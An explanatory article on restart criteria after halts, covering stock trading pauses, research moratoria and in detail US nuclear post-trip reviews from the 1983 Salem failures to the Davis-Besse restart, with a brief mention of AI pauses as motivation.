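# Restart criteria after reactor trips, trading halts and research moratoria

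## Halts, triggers and restart criteria

A restart criterion is a stated condition that must hold before a halted activity may resume. Nuclear plant operators work under such criteria after an emergency shutdown, stock exchanges after a stop in trading, and biologists after a moratorium on a dangerous kind of experiment. An AI pause is a deliberate stop in some part of AI development, usually the training of the most capable models. Proposals for one also raise the question of what would let developers start again.

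A reactor trip, or scram, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) entry *Scram*, this usually happens by rapid insertion of control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The plant's protection system does this automatically, or an operator does it by hand. NRC staff identify trips from plants' event reports, as *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* describes. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running tally that the website NukeWorker compiles from NRC data, lists 774 trips at US plants between January 2011 and early September 2026, 460 of them automatic. Over the last five full years there were about 41 a year, and reactors took 11 days on average to return to 95% power. Some shutdowns are much shorter. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear plant outages increased in September after remaining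 low during summer* (2018) includes automatic shutdowns of six days at Watts Bar in Tennessee and three days at Palo Verde in Arizona.

A trading halt stops the buying and selling of one stock or all stocks. The shortest kind is the trading pause, which automatically stops trading in one stock for five minutes after its price reaches a set band. These pauses are routine. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the body of exchanges and regulators that runs the scheme, records 10,763 in a single year, or about 43 per trading day. Market-wide halts are far rarer. They follow one-day falls of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 index, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors. Either of the smaller falls stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the afternoon, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges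 and regulators can also halt trading at their discretion. An exchange may stop trading in a company that is about to announce important news, typically for less than an hour, according to *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days when it thinks investors are at risk.

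A research moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop on a kind of research. Scientists can declare one themselves. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They announced a 60-day stop and ended it after a year. A government can also impose a moratorium by withholding money, which is called a funding pause. The best-known funding pause concerned gain-of-function research, experiments that give a biological agent new or enhanced properties. In October 2014, the U.S. Government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and aimed to settle the matter in less than a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research,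 lifted the pause 38 months later with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Moratoria are too rare for an average length to mean much, but both of these lasted several times as long as planned.

### Why the end of the trigger may not be enough

The trigger is the event or measured value that starts a halt. A good trigger is simple and quick, because it has to work before anyone knows what is wrong. Designers mostly worry about stopping too often or too late. A trading pause, for instance, begins only if a stock's best quote reaches the price band and stays there for 15 seconds. This delay greatly reduces the number of pauses. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, quotes reached a band 97,195 times in 2025, and a pause followed only about one time in nine.

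The restart criterion serves a different purpose from the trigger, so it is not just the trigger in reverse. If a reactor tripped because the pressure was too high, a drop in pressure is not enough by itself to justify a restart.

Suppose a reactor trips because the measured pressure in its cooling system has risen past a set value. The trip stops the chain reaction, so the fuel gives off far less heat and the reading soon returns to normal. Nobody knows what caused the high reading. A valve may have stuck shut, a controller may have failed, or the sensor may be broken and the pressure may never have risen. The operators can't tell which from the normal reading, because the shutdown would have brought the pressure down in nearly every case. If the valve is still stuck, a restart will recreate the condition that caused the trip, and the operators will be relying on protective equipment that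 they haven't checked since then.

A normal reading taken during a halt is weak evidence about what will happen after it. That is why a plant conducts its own investigation, called a post-trip review, before restarting. The NRC wanted every plant to have a programme for these reviews. Its *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) set the aim that staff should have "fully understood" both the cause of the shutdown and the response of the safety equipment before starting up again. The review may have to search widely, because most unplanned outages begin outside the reactor core, for example in the turbines or with bad weather, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

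Conversely, an activity can resume while the condition that triggered the halt persists. US trading restarts 15 minutes after a 7% fall whether or not the index has recovered, because the purpose of the halt is to give people time.

Machine designers build hardware that separates releasing a stop from restarting. Under European Union rules for machinery that apply from 20 January 2027, releasing an emergency stop button may only make a restart possible and must not restart the machine itself. Someone then has to start the machine deliberately, unless it runs in automatic mode and can restart by itself without creating a hazard.

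### Release by clock, by condition and by permission

A halt can end in three ways.

Release by clock means that the halt ends after a set time. Everyone knows the end time in advance, and nobody has to agree to the restart. It suits cases where the passage of time is enough to fix the problem. Fifteen minutes is enough for traders to read the news, reconsider and send in orders for a reopening auction (a single trade at one price, with which trading resumes). Where time doesn't fix the problem, an observer can learn very little from the end of the halt. FINRA warns investors that the end of an SEC suspension doesn't mean that the SEC's concerns about the company have gone away, because the law strictly limits how long a suspension can last. The people who set a time limit may also not keep to it, as the 60-day moratorium of 2012 showed.

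Under release by condition, a halt ends when a stated fact holds. Sometimes an engineer can test this fact. *Technical specifications*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a reactor operator whose equipment falls below the minimum performance needed for safe running to shut down, or take whatever remedial steps the plant's licence allows, until the equipment meets the minimum again. In other cases the fact is an event that may never happen, so no one can predict how long the halt will last. The 2014 funding pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy, which partly explains why a pause planned for under a year lasted more than three.

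Under release by permission, the halt ends when a named authority agrees. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, which is set to protect the barriers that contain radioactivity, the operator may not restart it without NRC authorisation. An authority can consider circumstances that the rule's writers did not foresee. It can also be slow or yield to pressure, and the people waiting may be unable to predict which.

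Conditions and permissions overlap more than these definitions suggest. Somebody has to judge whether a condition holds, and if that is open to dispute, the judgment works much like a permission. In the 2012 moratorium, the researchers made this judgment themselves. By Epstein's account, three of the leading ones called for work to resume on the ground that the conditions "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. A regulator might have agreed, but the researchers did not need a regulator's approval.

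Real rules combine the three, and the length of a halt depends heavily on whether they are joined with "and" or "or". After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must review the cause and also obtain the NRC's authorisation, so the halt lasts as long as the slower of the two. A FINRA halt on a stock traded outside the exchanges ends when FINRA gives notice or after ten business days, whichever comes first, though FINRA can extend it. Adding a fixed period with "or" sets a maximum wait, while adding it with "and" sets only a minimum, and the halt may still continue indefinitely.

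### Five questions for any restart rule

Knowing the kind of release still leaves a good deal open. Five questions bring out most of the rest:

1. What must be true before the activity resumes?
2. What evidence shows that it is true?
3. Who decides?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. Can the activity resume in part?

In a hypothetical factory that slices carrots and packs them into jars, a metal detector over the belt picks up something in one of the jars, and the line stops. A worker removes the jar, and the detector reads clear.

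If the restart rule is "the detector reads clear", the line can start at once even if no one knows where the metal came from, which repeats the reactor mistake. A better rule would require finding the source and putting every jar packed since the last good check back through the detector.

Suppose the source is a slicer blade with a piece missing from its edge. Good evidence for restarting would be that the fragments from the jar fit the gap exactly. If they don't fill it, there is more metal in the carrots. The staff might also pass a test piece of known size under the detector to show that it would catch another fragment. A clear reading over an empty belt is evidence of almost nothing, though it would satisfy a careless inspector.

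Choosing who decides is difficult because the shift manager knows the machines best but also answers for the number of jars that leave the building. Waiting costs money in any industry. The U.S. Energy Information Administration notes that a reactor earns nothing while it is down for refuelling, and that operators try to bring it back as quickly as possible. The quality manager has less reason to hurry but probably knows less about slicers. The factory could require both signatures, but this is another "and" rule and would mean a longer wait.

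Suppose it is two in the morning and the quality manager is asleep. The default is what happens if nobody acts: the halt either lapses or continues. If a timer restarts the belt after ten minutes, anyone worried about metal has ten minutes to intervene. If the line stays down until somebody signs, whoever wants the jars has to wake the manager. The facts about the blade are the same in both cases, but the default determines who has to act. This is easy to miss because written rules often don't state the default.

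The factory may be able to resume in part. If it has a second line with its own slicer, running that line lowers the cost of waiting and takes some of the pressure off whoever is looking for the cause. Partial halts are common in real rules too. When the government paused gain-of-function funding in 2014, tests on naturally occurring viruses could mostly continue, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) allowed the head of a funding agency to exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations allows for shutting down only the affected part of the process. But it is hard to know which part is affected. If both slicers have blades from the same bad batch, the second line is no safer than the first, and the factory won't know that until it has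 found out why the first blade broke.

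## Finding the cause before a reactor restarts

The US rules on post-trip reviews go back to February 1983, when a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey twice failed to trip automatically. The staff did not notice the first failure, on 22 February, and restarted the reactor. The same equipment failed again on 25 February.

### Two failed trips at Salem

An automatic trip at Salem depended on two large switches called trip breakers, according to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's report to the agency's commissioners. The breakers supplied current to the latches that held up the control rods. If either breaker opened, the latches let go and the rods fell into the core. Sensors measured variables such as the water level in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. When enough sensors read past a set value, the protection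 system cut power to an electromagnet that held back a spring on each breaker. The spring then moved a lever that opened the breaker. An operator who tripped the reactor by hand also activated a separate, stronger device on each breaker, which the automatic signal did not operate.

Breakers of this type had already failed at the neighbouring Unit 2, once during a test in August 1982 and once during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Only one breaker stuck each time. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), blamed the January failure on dirt and corrosion. PSE&G said that staff then also cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the breakers at Unit 1 while a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised. Westinghouse later said that its technician had reported work on only one breaker.

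On 22 February, Unit 1 lost part of its electrical supply while switching between sources. This knocked out control of the water flow to the steam generators, and their water level fell. About 20 seconds later the level reached the trip point and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. By then the shift supervisor had decided to trip the reactor by hand. The operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on before tripping the reactor. Because the manual trip came so soon after the automatic signal, the result looked much like a successful automatic trip. The operators then cleared the alarm panel that showed which signal had arrived first, without noting which one it was.

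PSE&G reviewed the trip. But according to SAIC's *Review of Licensee and Applicant Responses to NRC Generic Letter 83-28* (1985), a contractor's study for the NRC, Salem's written procedures required staff only to determine the cause of a trip, and named the people who could then authorise a restart. An electrical fault and low water were enough to explain this trip, so the plant could meet its own restart criterion without anybody checking whether the breakers had worked.

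The next failure came at 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, while the reactor was starting up and at 12% of full power, according to What is Nuclear's short summary, *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. One steam generator ran low on water, the protection system sent its signal, and again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They were reacting to the general state of the plant, and took about half an hour to realise that the automatic trip had failed. The next day an NRC team arrived and asked questions. PSE&G's staff rechecked the computer printout for 22 February and found the earlier failure.

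A proper review after 22 February would have started with that printout. The plant's computer listed signals and equipment responses in order, with times, so a reader who understood the timings could tell that the automatic signal had not opened the breakers. Salem's reviewers did not know the printouts well enough. (SAIC gives a different account, in which the plant had not kept the printout. The NRC staff wrote theirs within seven weeks of the event, and it is hard to see how PSE&G could have established the earlier failure without some record of it.)

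A good review had to find out why a part failed, because spotting the failure might not have been enough to prevent another. In January the staff had found a stuck breaker at Unit 2 and treated it as a cleaning problem. Less than seven weeks later, both breakers at Unit 1 stuck. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, if a reactor fails to trip when it should, the cooling system could rupture, or valves in the emergency cooling system could distort, badly enough to melt the core. The NRC staff's analysis found that Salem had some margin, since the pressure would stay within design limits if operators stopped the turbine within about 90 seconds of losing the water supply, even with the reactor still running.

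### What PSE&G had to put right

Before restarting the reactor, PSE&G had to explain why the breakers had stuck, but those who examined them disagreed. PSE&G blamed poor lubrication. Westinghouse, which had made the breakers and so had an interest in the answer, found a bent spring and a missing washer, among other things, and concluded that its design and manufacturing were not at fault. The Franklin Research Center, a consultant to the NRC, found several contributors, including dust, wear and more frequent use than the designers intended, but no single main cause.

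By then nobody could make the parts fail again. PSE&G's staff had lubricated them after 25 February, which would have hidden any fault caused by friction. The NRC staff attributed the failures to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance, and judged the cause "sufficiently identified for restart".

Root-cause analysis traces each fault back through its causes to one whose correction should prevent a repeat. At Salem the mechanism stuck largely because it was worn and poorly lubricated. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. Its staff did not know about two 1974 Westinghouse bulletins with maintenance advice. When staff worked on the breakers in January, planners classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department never reviewed it. The breakers were missing from the list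 planners used to look up a component's safety class. The NRC staff saw managers' failure to insist that people follow procedures as the underlying problem.

Faults earlier in this chain generally take longer to correct, and a plant can't reasonably stay shut until its management is perfect. The NRC staff therefore separated the work PSE&G had to finish before restarting from the work it could do afterward.

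The breakers first needed new mechanisms, which passed 25 tests at the manufacturer and at least ten more on the breakers without a failure. Staff would now also test the breakers in the 24 hours before every startup. PSE&G gave its operators a new instruction to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panel showed that an automatic trip was due, without stopping to assess the plant. All 56 licensed staff took a course on this, but when NRC reviewers sampled five of the test papers, only one of the five trainees had listed the seven steps of a manual trip without error. PSE&G agreed to have every operator perform the steps in a control room or simulator before the restart.

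In a much larger search for other mistakes like January's, PSE&G's staff reviewed about 15,670 maintenance orders that planners had marked as unrelated to safety. They found 35 that planners had misclassified under the practice of the time. Apart from the breakers, the NRC staff saw no significant effect on safety from any of these. A longer endurance test of the breakers and a replacement for the switch with the loose handle could wait until after the restart.

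The reactor was still shut down on 11 April, more than six weeks after the February failures. The NRC staff concluded that PSE&G had identified and resolved the underlying causes and that Salem could restart.

### Generic Letter 83-28 and the restart criteria

Other plants might have had the same weaknesses, so in July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28 to every company that operated a US reactor or was building one. Operators had 120 days to reply under oath, and the NRC ranked post-trip review among the highest-priority items. The text of item 1.1 appears in the copy of the letter attached to a filing by the utility Public Service Company of Colorado, *John F. Doherty; Petition for Rulemaking, Docket No. PRM-50-40* (1986).

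Under item 1.1, each company had to describe how it analysed unplanned shutdowns and decided that a plant could restart safely. The description had to cover the criteria for an acceptable restart and the reviewers' responsibilities, authority, qualifications and training. It also had to cover the sources of information they would use and how they would compare the event with expected plant behaviour. Companies had to say when they would call for an independent assessment and how they would preserve physical evidence for it, and they had to combine all of this into a systematic procedure.

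The NRC did not tell the companies what their restart criteria should be. Its staff read the replies, took the best features, and turned them into guidelines for judging every plant. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* gives the restart criteria, which a plant should meet before anyone authorises a restart:

1. The review team has determined the root cause of the trip and the sequence of events that led to it.
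2. Staff have taken near-term corrective action to remedy the cause.
3. The team has analysed how the major safety systems responded and found the response within specified limits.
4. The review has not uncovered a potential safety concern, such as a root cause that occurs much more often than expected.
5. If the plant fails any of these criteria, its operations review committee, or a group with similar authority and experience, makes an independent assessment.

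Salem's old rule covered little more than the cause of the trip. The check on safety systems is separate because protective equipment can be broken even when operators know exactly why the reactor tripped. The frequency criterion covers harmless trips with well-understood causes, which may still be a bad sign if they keep happening.

The rest of the guidelines deal mostly with people and evidence. The team leader should rank at least as high as a shift supervisor and hold, or have held, a senior operator's licence for the plant. The other main reviewer should be a shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the operators on safety, or another engineer trained in how reactors behave during disturbances. Both must agree to the restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays shut down until the review committee or its equivalent has considered the trip.

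The team should compare the plant's behaviour with its official safety analysis and, where possible, with earlier trips of the same kind. Staff should preserve all the physical evidence an independent assessor would need. PSE&G's staff failed to do this when they lubricated the breaker parts. The company should also send the NRC copies of its procedures.

### The records a reviewer needs

Applying these criteria requires good records, which are the subject of item 1.2. A plant must be able to record, recall and display enough data for its staff to diagnose an unplanned shutdown before restarting, and to check that the safety equipment worked. Mills (1983) quotes this requirement in *Response to Generic Letter 83-28*, written for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company.

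SAIC turned this into specific criteria for two kinds of recorder. A sequence-of-events recorder logs changes of state, such as a breaker opening, and should distinguish events about 100 milliseconds apart. On 22 February the automatic signal and the manual trip came so close together that a much coarser record might not have shown which had worked. A time-history recorder tracks quantities that vary continuously, such as pressure. It should take a reading at least every 10 seconds and keep the readings from five minutes before the trip until at least ten minutes after it.

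Both recorders need a power supply that keeps working if the plant's fails. For a pressurised-water reactor, the type used at Salem, SAIC listed 24 things to record, including control rod position, neutron flux, cooling-system pressure and the water level in the steam generators. The plant should keep the data for the rest of its life so that later reviewers can use it for comparison.

Many plants were slow to meet the standard for recording data about a trip. In July 1985, SAIC reported on 24 replies, some of them covering several reactors. All 24 either fell short or gave too little information on which quantities the plant recorded, how its time-history recorders performed, and how long it kept the data. Two years earlier, TVA's reply for its Watts Bar plant described a computer that kept eight main readings from two minutes before a trip until three minutes after. TVA said it planned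 no changes.

A complete record is also of little use if the reviewers can't read it. PSE&G trained its operations staff on the February printouts, but the NRC staff doubted that this would prepare them to read printouts of other events. PSE&G agreed to have a supervisor who specialised in instruments personally read the printout after every trip, before any restart.

### One plant's procedure

The Vermont Yankee plant wrote its procedure in response to the generic letter. Under *Post Trip Review* (1984), the review begins once the crew has stabilised the plant, so that it doesn't distract them from operating safely. The shift engineer and any available operators collect the computer logs, chart recordings and eyewitness observations.

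The shift supervisor and shift engineer then reconstruct the sequence of events to try to establish what caused the trip, whether the important equipment behaved as expected, and whether the trip damaged anything. They have to look beyond the obvious explanation, for example at unexpected alarms and equipment that was slow to respond. They fill in a seven-page form, which the operations supervisor reviews.

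Senior managers then apply three restart criteria. Staff must have found and corrected the cause of the trip. The major equipment must have worked properly, or staff must have repaired and successfully tested it. The plant must have responded as expected, or staff must have understood and corrected any abnormal response. If all three criteria are met, the plant manager can approve the restart, even by telephone.

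If the cause of a reactor trip hasn't been found, a Post Trip Committee takes over. It includes at least the operations superintendent and the operations supervisor, who can bring in people from other departments. The committee looks for the most probable cause, decides what further tests and monitoring the plant needs, and sets the conditions for a restart. The plant manager then decides whether to accept its recommendation. The procedure sets no deadline, so by default the reactor stays shut down.

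The committee was not very independent, because both of its permanent members ran operations and one of them had already reviewed the report. Vermont Yankee also had a broader review committee of the kind the NRC's guidelines call for, but that committee considered trip reports at its next scheduled meeting, which could fall after the restart.

Plants also differed in how senior the decision-maker had to be. At TVA's Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the shift engineer on duty could authorise a restart. Under Salem's new procedure, the operations manager decided clear cases and the general manager decided unclear ones. When the NRC staff asked why the general manager didn't decide every case, PSE&G answered that he or his assistant would always know the circumstances and could overrule the operations manager.

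### When nobody can find the cause

A US plant may restart after a trip that nobody can explain. Item 1.1 gives an unidentified cause as an example of when a competent group should examine the event before anyone authorises a restart, which implies that the group may let the restart go ahead. In effect, release by condition gives way to release by permission, and for an ordinary trip the permission comes from within the plant. (Some events require the NRC's approval as well.)

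The Vermont Yankee procedure is frank about this. It treats some false alarms with no identifiable cause as a fact of life. If the safety systems responded properly, the reviewers can recommend a restart on four conditions:

- They have considered any further reasonable steps to find the cause.
- The trip did no physical damage, and the plant stayed within the limits of its approved safety analysis.
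- They have considered any reasonable way to get more information.
- They are satisfied that the trip is reasonably unlikely to recur.

These conditions vary widely in strength. Staff can check for damage and compare the readings with the safety analysis, but two of the conditions require them only to "consider" doing more, which a short conversation might satisfy. The condition about recurrence is hard to assess because staff may not know what the fault was, and so can't easily say how likely it is to return. The plant's history helps a little, since a single unexplained trip in ten years is less worrying than a third in one year.

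It makes sense to be more lenient about an unknown cause than about faulty safety equipment. If an unexplained fault comes back and the protection system works, the reactor trips again, which is expensive but usually safe. If the protection system itself has an undiscovered fault, the next trip may not happen. Salem was in the second situation on 22 February, when the cause of the trip was clear but the protection system had failed.

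Other plants relied more openly on a manager's judgment. At Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the station manager had to consider the review committee's recommendations and determine whether staff had adequately analysed the cause and circumstances of the trip. At Sequoyah, an unknown cause led to further investigation and a recommendation to the shift engineer.

In November 1985, John Doherty petitioned the NRC for a stricter rule. If a plant could not determine the cause of a trip within eight hours, it would have to go into cold shutdown, with the cooling water below boiling point, until staff had studied the event further. He took the idea from an NRC report that described one company's policy. He pointed out that Salem's rules had let senior managers authorise a restart when nobody could identify the cause.

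Public Service Company of Colorado, which owned Fort St. Vrain, replied that the NRC and the plants had already dealt with the problem, and that cold shutdown did not mean the same thing at every reactor. An eight-hour limit might also produce more wrong answers. Cooling a reactor down and heating it up again makes the outage longer, so staff in the seventh hour would have a strong reason to settle on any plausible cause.

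### Whether commercial pressure shortens reviews

By 17 August 2026, Unit 1 of the St. Lucie plant in Florida was back at full power after a manual shutdown. *'No cause for worry'* (Hatfield, 2026) reported that the owner, Florida Power & Light, blamed dropped control rods. That explains the shutdown much as low water explained Salem's trip. A reviewer would still need to find out why the rods dropped and whether everything else had worked.

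The people who decide whether to restart a reactor work for the company that loses income while it is down, so one could reasonably expect them to finish their reviews too early, particularly where a shift engineer can approve the restart alone.

Some of the evidence fits this worry. Salem restarted within three days of a failure that its own printout would have revealed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, reviewed safety practices at US plants in 2010 and concluded that problems staff had recognised but misdiagnosed or left unresolved often caused significant events or made them worse. It also said NRC inspectors too often dealt with a single broken device without asking why the owner had missed it.

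None of this shows that money was the reason. Staff can misdiagnose a fault even with plenty of time. In Salem's case, the NRC staff blamed the missing review procedure, poor training and weak enforcement of rules. They also named corporate managers' attitude to safety in setting priorities as a main cause of the events. That comes closer to the objection, but they did not say that anyone had cut the review short to save money.

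The usual reply is that a bad review costs more than a good one. The Salem case supports this. Spending a few more hours studying the printout on 22 February would have cost much less than the shutdown of more than six weeks that followed the failure on 25 February. An owner who restarts a reactor without fixing the cause of a trip can also expect to lose more income when it trips again.

The owner's financial self-interest is a better safeguard for finding the cause of a trip than for checking the safety equipment, which is the check that was missed at Salem. A reactor with a stuck trip breaker produces just as much electricity as one with a good breaker, so the owner may not lose money from the fault until the next time the reactor needs to trip. The NRC's guidelines help by letting either reviewer block a restart, although both reviewers work for the plant.

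## When a reactor's restart needs the regulator's permission

In the United States, a plant's own staff can decide to restart a reactor after an ordinary trip without the nuclear regulator's approval. At Sequoyah, the shift engineer on duty could make that decision alone.

After the reforms that followed the Salem failures of 1983, companies still determined when a plant could restart safely. A separate entry in the NRC's list of reforms covers the agency's own role in restart decisions. It was meant to improve the agency's judgment of how serious an event was and what it meant for a restart, but it doesn't require a plant to ask permission before restarting.

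The NRC can still step in. In 1997 it kept at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress (then the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office). If NRC managers object to a restart, they can get the company to agree to wait, or order it to. But the plant restarts unless someone at the NRC acts, whereas in cases that go to a higher level at the NRC, the reactor stays shut until the NRC agrees.

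### When a reactor exceeds a safety limit

The clearest case is the rule on safety limits in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.36 (10 CFR 50.36). If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for its steps to prevent a repeat. It must then get the NRC's authorisation before restarting the reactor. The regulation sets no test or deadline for that authorisation, so the reactor stays shut for as long as the NRC takes to decide.

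A neighbouring paragraph covers limiting safety system settings, the values at which automatic protection acts. If a variable has a safety limit, the company must choose a setting that lets the protection correct the problem before the variable exceeds that limit.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the safety limit on pressure is 100 and the trip setting is 90. A rise in pressure could then go one of three ways:

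- The pressure reaches 90, the reactor trips, and the pressure peaks at 94. The protection has worked, and the plant decides when to restart.
- The pressure passes 90 without an automatic trip, and someone in the control room trips the reactor by hand at 93. The company must take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown. It has the same duties to notify the NRC, review the matter and record the cause, but this paragraph has no clause about authorisation.
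- The pressure reaches 101. The company needs the NRC's authorisation to restart.

At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, the automatic trip failed twice and operators had to shut the reactor down manually. The regulation didn't require the NRC's permission to restart after such a failure, but the NRC evaluated the restart anyway. A company therefore can't count on making the decision alone, even when the regulation doesn't require permission.

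The rule arguably uses the wrong criterion. A pressure reading one unit over the safety limit makes the NRC's permission compulsory, but a total failure of the automatic trip does not, even though the failure probably reveals more about the state of the plant. In the rule's favour, a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit may have damaged barriers. A reading over the limit is also hard to dispute, whereas establishing whether the automatic protection worked can take days, as it did at Salem.

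### Millstone, Salem and Cooper

A plant can also need permission to restart because the NRC has lost confidence in how the company runs it, even if no reading has passed a limit. Typically the company shuts the plant down itself, with considerable NRC involvement, and the NRC then keeps it shut until the company has dealt with its problems. By 1997 the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep on duty.

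GAO examined three troubled sites: Salem, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska. PSE&G shut down both of Salem's reactors in mid-1995. The NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter, which records what a company has committed to do, and drew up a restart plan in February 1996. The NRC required PSE&G to address 43 deficiencies before restarting. All but five had existed while the reactors were running, and two had lasted six or seven years. PSE&G's own list of work to finish before restarting had about 31,000 items.

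One of Salem's faults shows how such problems could last. On 26 January 1995, workers at Unit 2 discovered that a valve would not open automatically. The plant's technical specifications allowed three days to repair it, and then 12 hours to shut down the reactor. But the reactor ran until 7 June, because staff had wrongly decided that being able to operate the valve by hand meant it was working as required. (Twelve years earlier, a manual trip at Unit 1 had similarly hidden the failure of the automatic one.) The restart rule was a sound release by condition, but it was never applied because the people responsible for it didn't think the condition had failed.

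In 1993, the NRC knew about a leak in a high-pressure steam line at Millstone and let the company keep the reactor running. Workers made about 30 attempts over 74 days to fix the leak, but eventually made it worse and had to shut the reactor down. An inspector told GAO that the NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but that regional managers had overruled him because they saw no basis for one in the regulations.

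GAO attributed this to the NRC trusting backup systems to keep plants safe even when some equipment was broken, and trusting companies' promises to improve. The NRC also had no precise definition of safety, and several current and former inspectors said they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one.

GAO thought that keeping a plant shut until its owner had fixed everything was effective, but that the NRC often did it too late. The NRC had far more influence over a company whose reactor was shut than over one whose reactor was running, because a shutdown cost the company between $249,000 and $310,000 a day. In the 1996 fiscal year, the NRC fined 28 plants a total of $3.7 million, about what one plant would lose in two weeks of standing idle.

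The NRC could also waste the influence it had over a shut plant. The Cooper nuclear plant was shut for nine months in 1994 and 1995 because of safety system failures, and could not restart without the NRC's approval. NRC inspectors told GAO that the agency had relied on the company's plans and promises, and on the company to monitor its own progress. Performance improved for several months and then quickly declined. A later NRC audit found that many of the promised corrections had not happened.

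These plants were not typical, because GAO chose them in response to two senators' worries about sites that had deteriorated under the NRC's oversight. GAO also reported that the industry's overall safety performance was good and improving. But Cooper shows that requiring a regulator's permission doesn't guarantee a stricter check than the operator's own, since the company is still more or less judging itself when the regulator accepts a promise as evidence.

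### The oversight panel and its restart checklist

Chapter 0350 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), is the current procedure for plants that have shut down after serious performance problems or a significant event. The NRC's regional administrator decides whether to use it, with the agreement of the director of reactor regulation at headquarters.

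The decision depends partly on how well the company understands its own problems. The plant is a stronger candidate for Chapter 0350 if the company is still discovering what is wrong, but normal oversight may be enough if the company already understands the problems more fully and has a suitable plan.

The regional administrator then appoints an oversight panel, typically about nine NRC officials from the region and headquarters, including the senior inspector at the plant. The panel draws up a restart checklist for the regional administrator to approve. Each entry lists an issue, its importance for safety, who is responsible for it and the inspection report that supports closing it.

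The checklist can include problems that had nothing to do with the shutdown. According to NEI Magazine, the NRC grades inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness, and any issue graded white or higher qualifies. So does a failure by managers to keep earlier problems from recurring. Another criterion covers any issue that leaves the NRC without assurance that the company "can or will" operate without undue risk. Applying that criterion requires an open-ended judgment about the company's competence and honesty, which instrument readings cannot settle.

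Some repairs can wait until after the restart, as they could at Salem in 1983, but the panel must record why. NRC staff must independently verify that the company has completed the others. This step is missing from the account of Cooper. The panel also assesses an outside evaluation of the plant's safety culture, which is roughly how seriously its people take safety when it conflicts with other goals. It holds a public meeting near the site before any approval.

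The panel only makes a recommendation. The regional administrator decides, but needs the agreement of the director of reactor regulation and a deputy executive director. The NRC's five commissioners usually leave the matter to their staff, although a plant they have shut down by formal order may need their approval. The panel normally stays in place for three to six months after the restart.

### Davis-Besse, 2002–2004

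Davis-Besse, in Ohio, went through an earlier version of this process. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company shut down the reactor, which hadn't tripped, on 16 February 2002 to refuel it and inspect the nozzles where the control rod drives pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had asked about these nozzles the previous August, after two other reactors turned out to have cracked ones. On 6 March, FirstEnergy's employees found a cavity in the steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks in a nozzle for a long time and corroded the metal.

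Within a week, on 13 March, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter with six commitments, which NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) reproduces. FirstEnergy had to preserve the damaged parts as evidence, find the root cause, look for similar damage in the rest of the cooling system, and get the NRC's approval for its repair plans. It also had to produce a schedule for assessing how dangerous the damage had been, and meet with the NRC to obtain approval before restarting.

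The NRC set up an oversight panel on 29 April and issued the restart checklist on 16 August. After three updates, the checklist had 31 items under seven headings. Some concerned the lid, which FirstEnergy replaced with one from a cancelled plant at Midland, Michigan, but many had little to do with it. For example, FirstEnergy had to modify and test the pumps that inject water at high pressure in an emergency, because it had found that debris could damage them. Nine items covered the company's programmes, such as those for controlling corrosion, monitoring leaks and correcting known faults. One of these items was a process for ensuring that the records and statements FirstEnergy gave the NRC were complete and accurate.

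FirstEnergy at one point hoped to restart the reactor in April 2003, according to NEI Magazine. It did not formally request approval until 23 November. An NRC team checked the plant's readiness in December and found problems with how staff operated it, so a second team had to check whether FirstEnergy had resolved them.

The NRC sometimes closed an item without the problem being fully resolved. Its staff accepted FirstEnergy's root cause analysis as "a plausible scenario", although they had no direct physical evidence for the details and could not definitely establish the speed or sequence of the corrosion. They judged this enough because the reactor now had a different lid. The programme for correcting faults still had deficiencies, but the NRC accepted it for restart along with FirstEnergy's commitments to improve it further.

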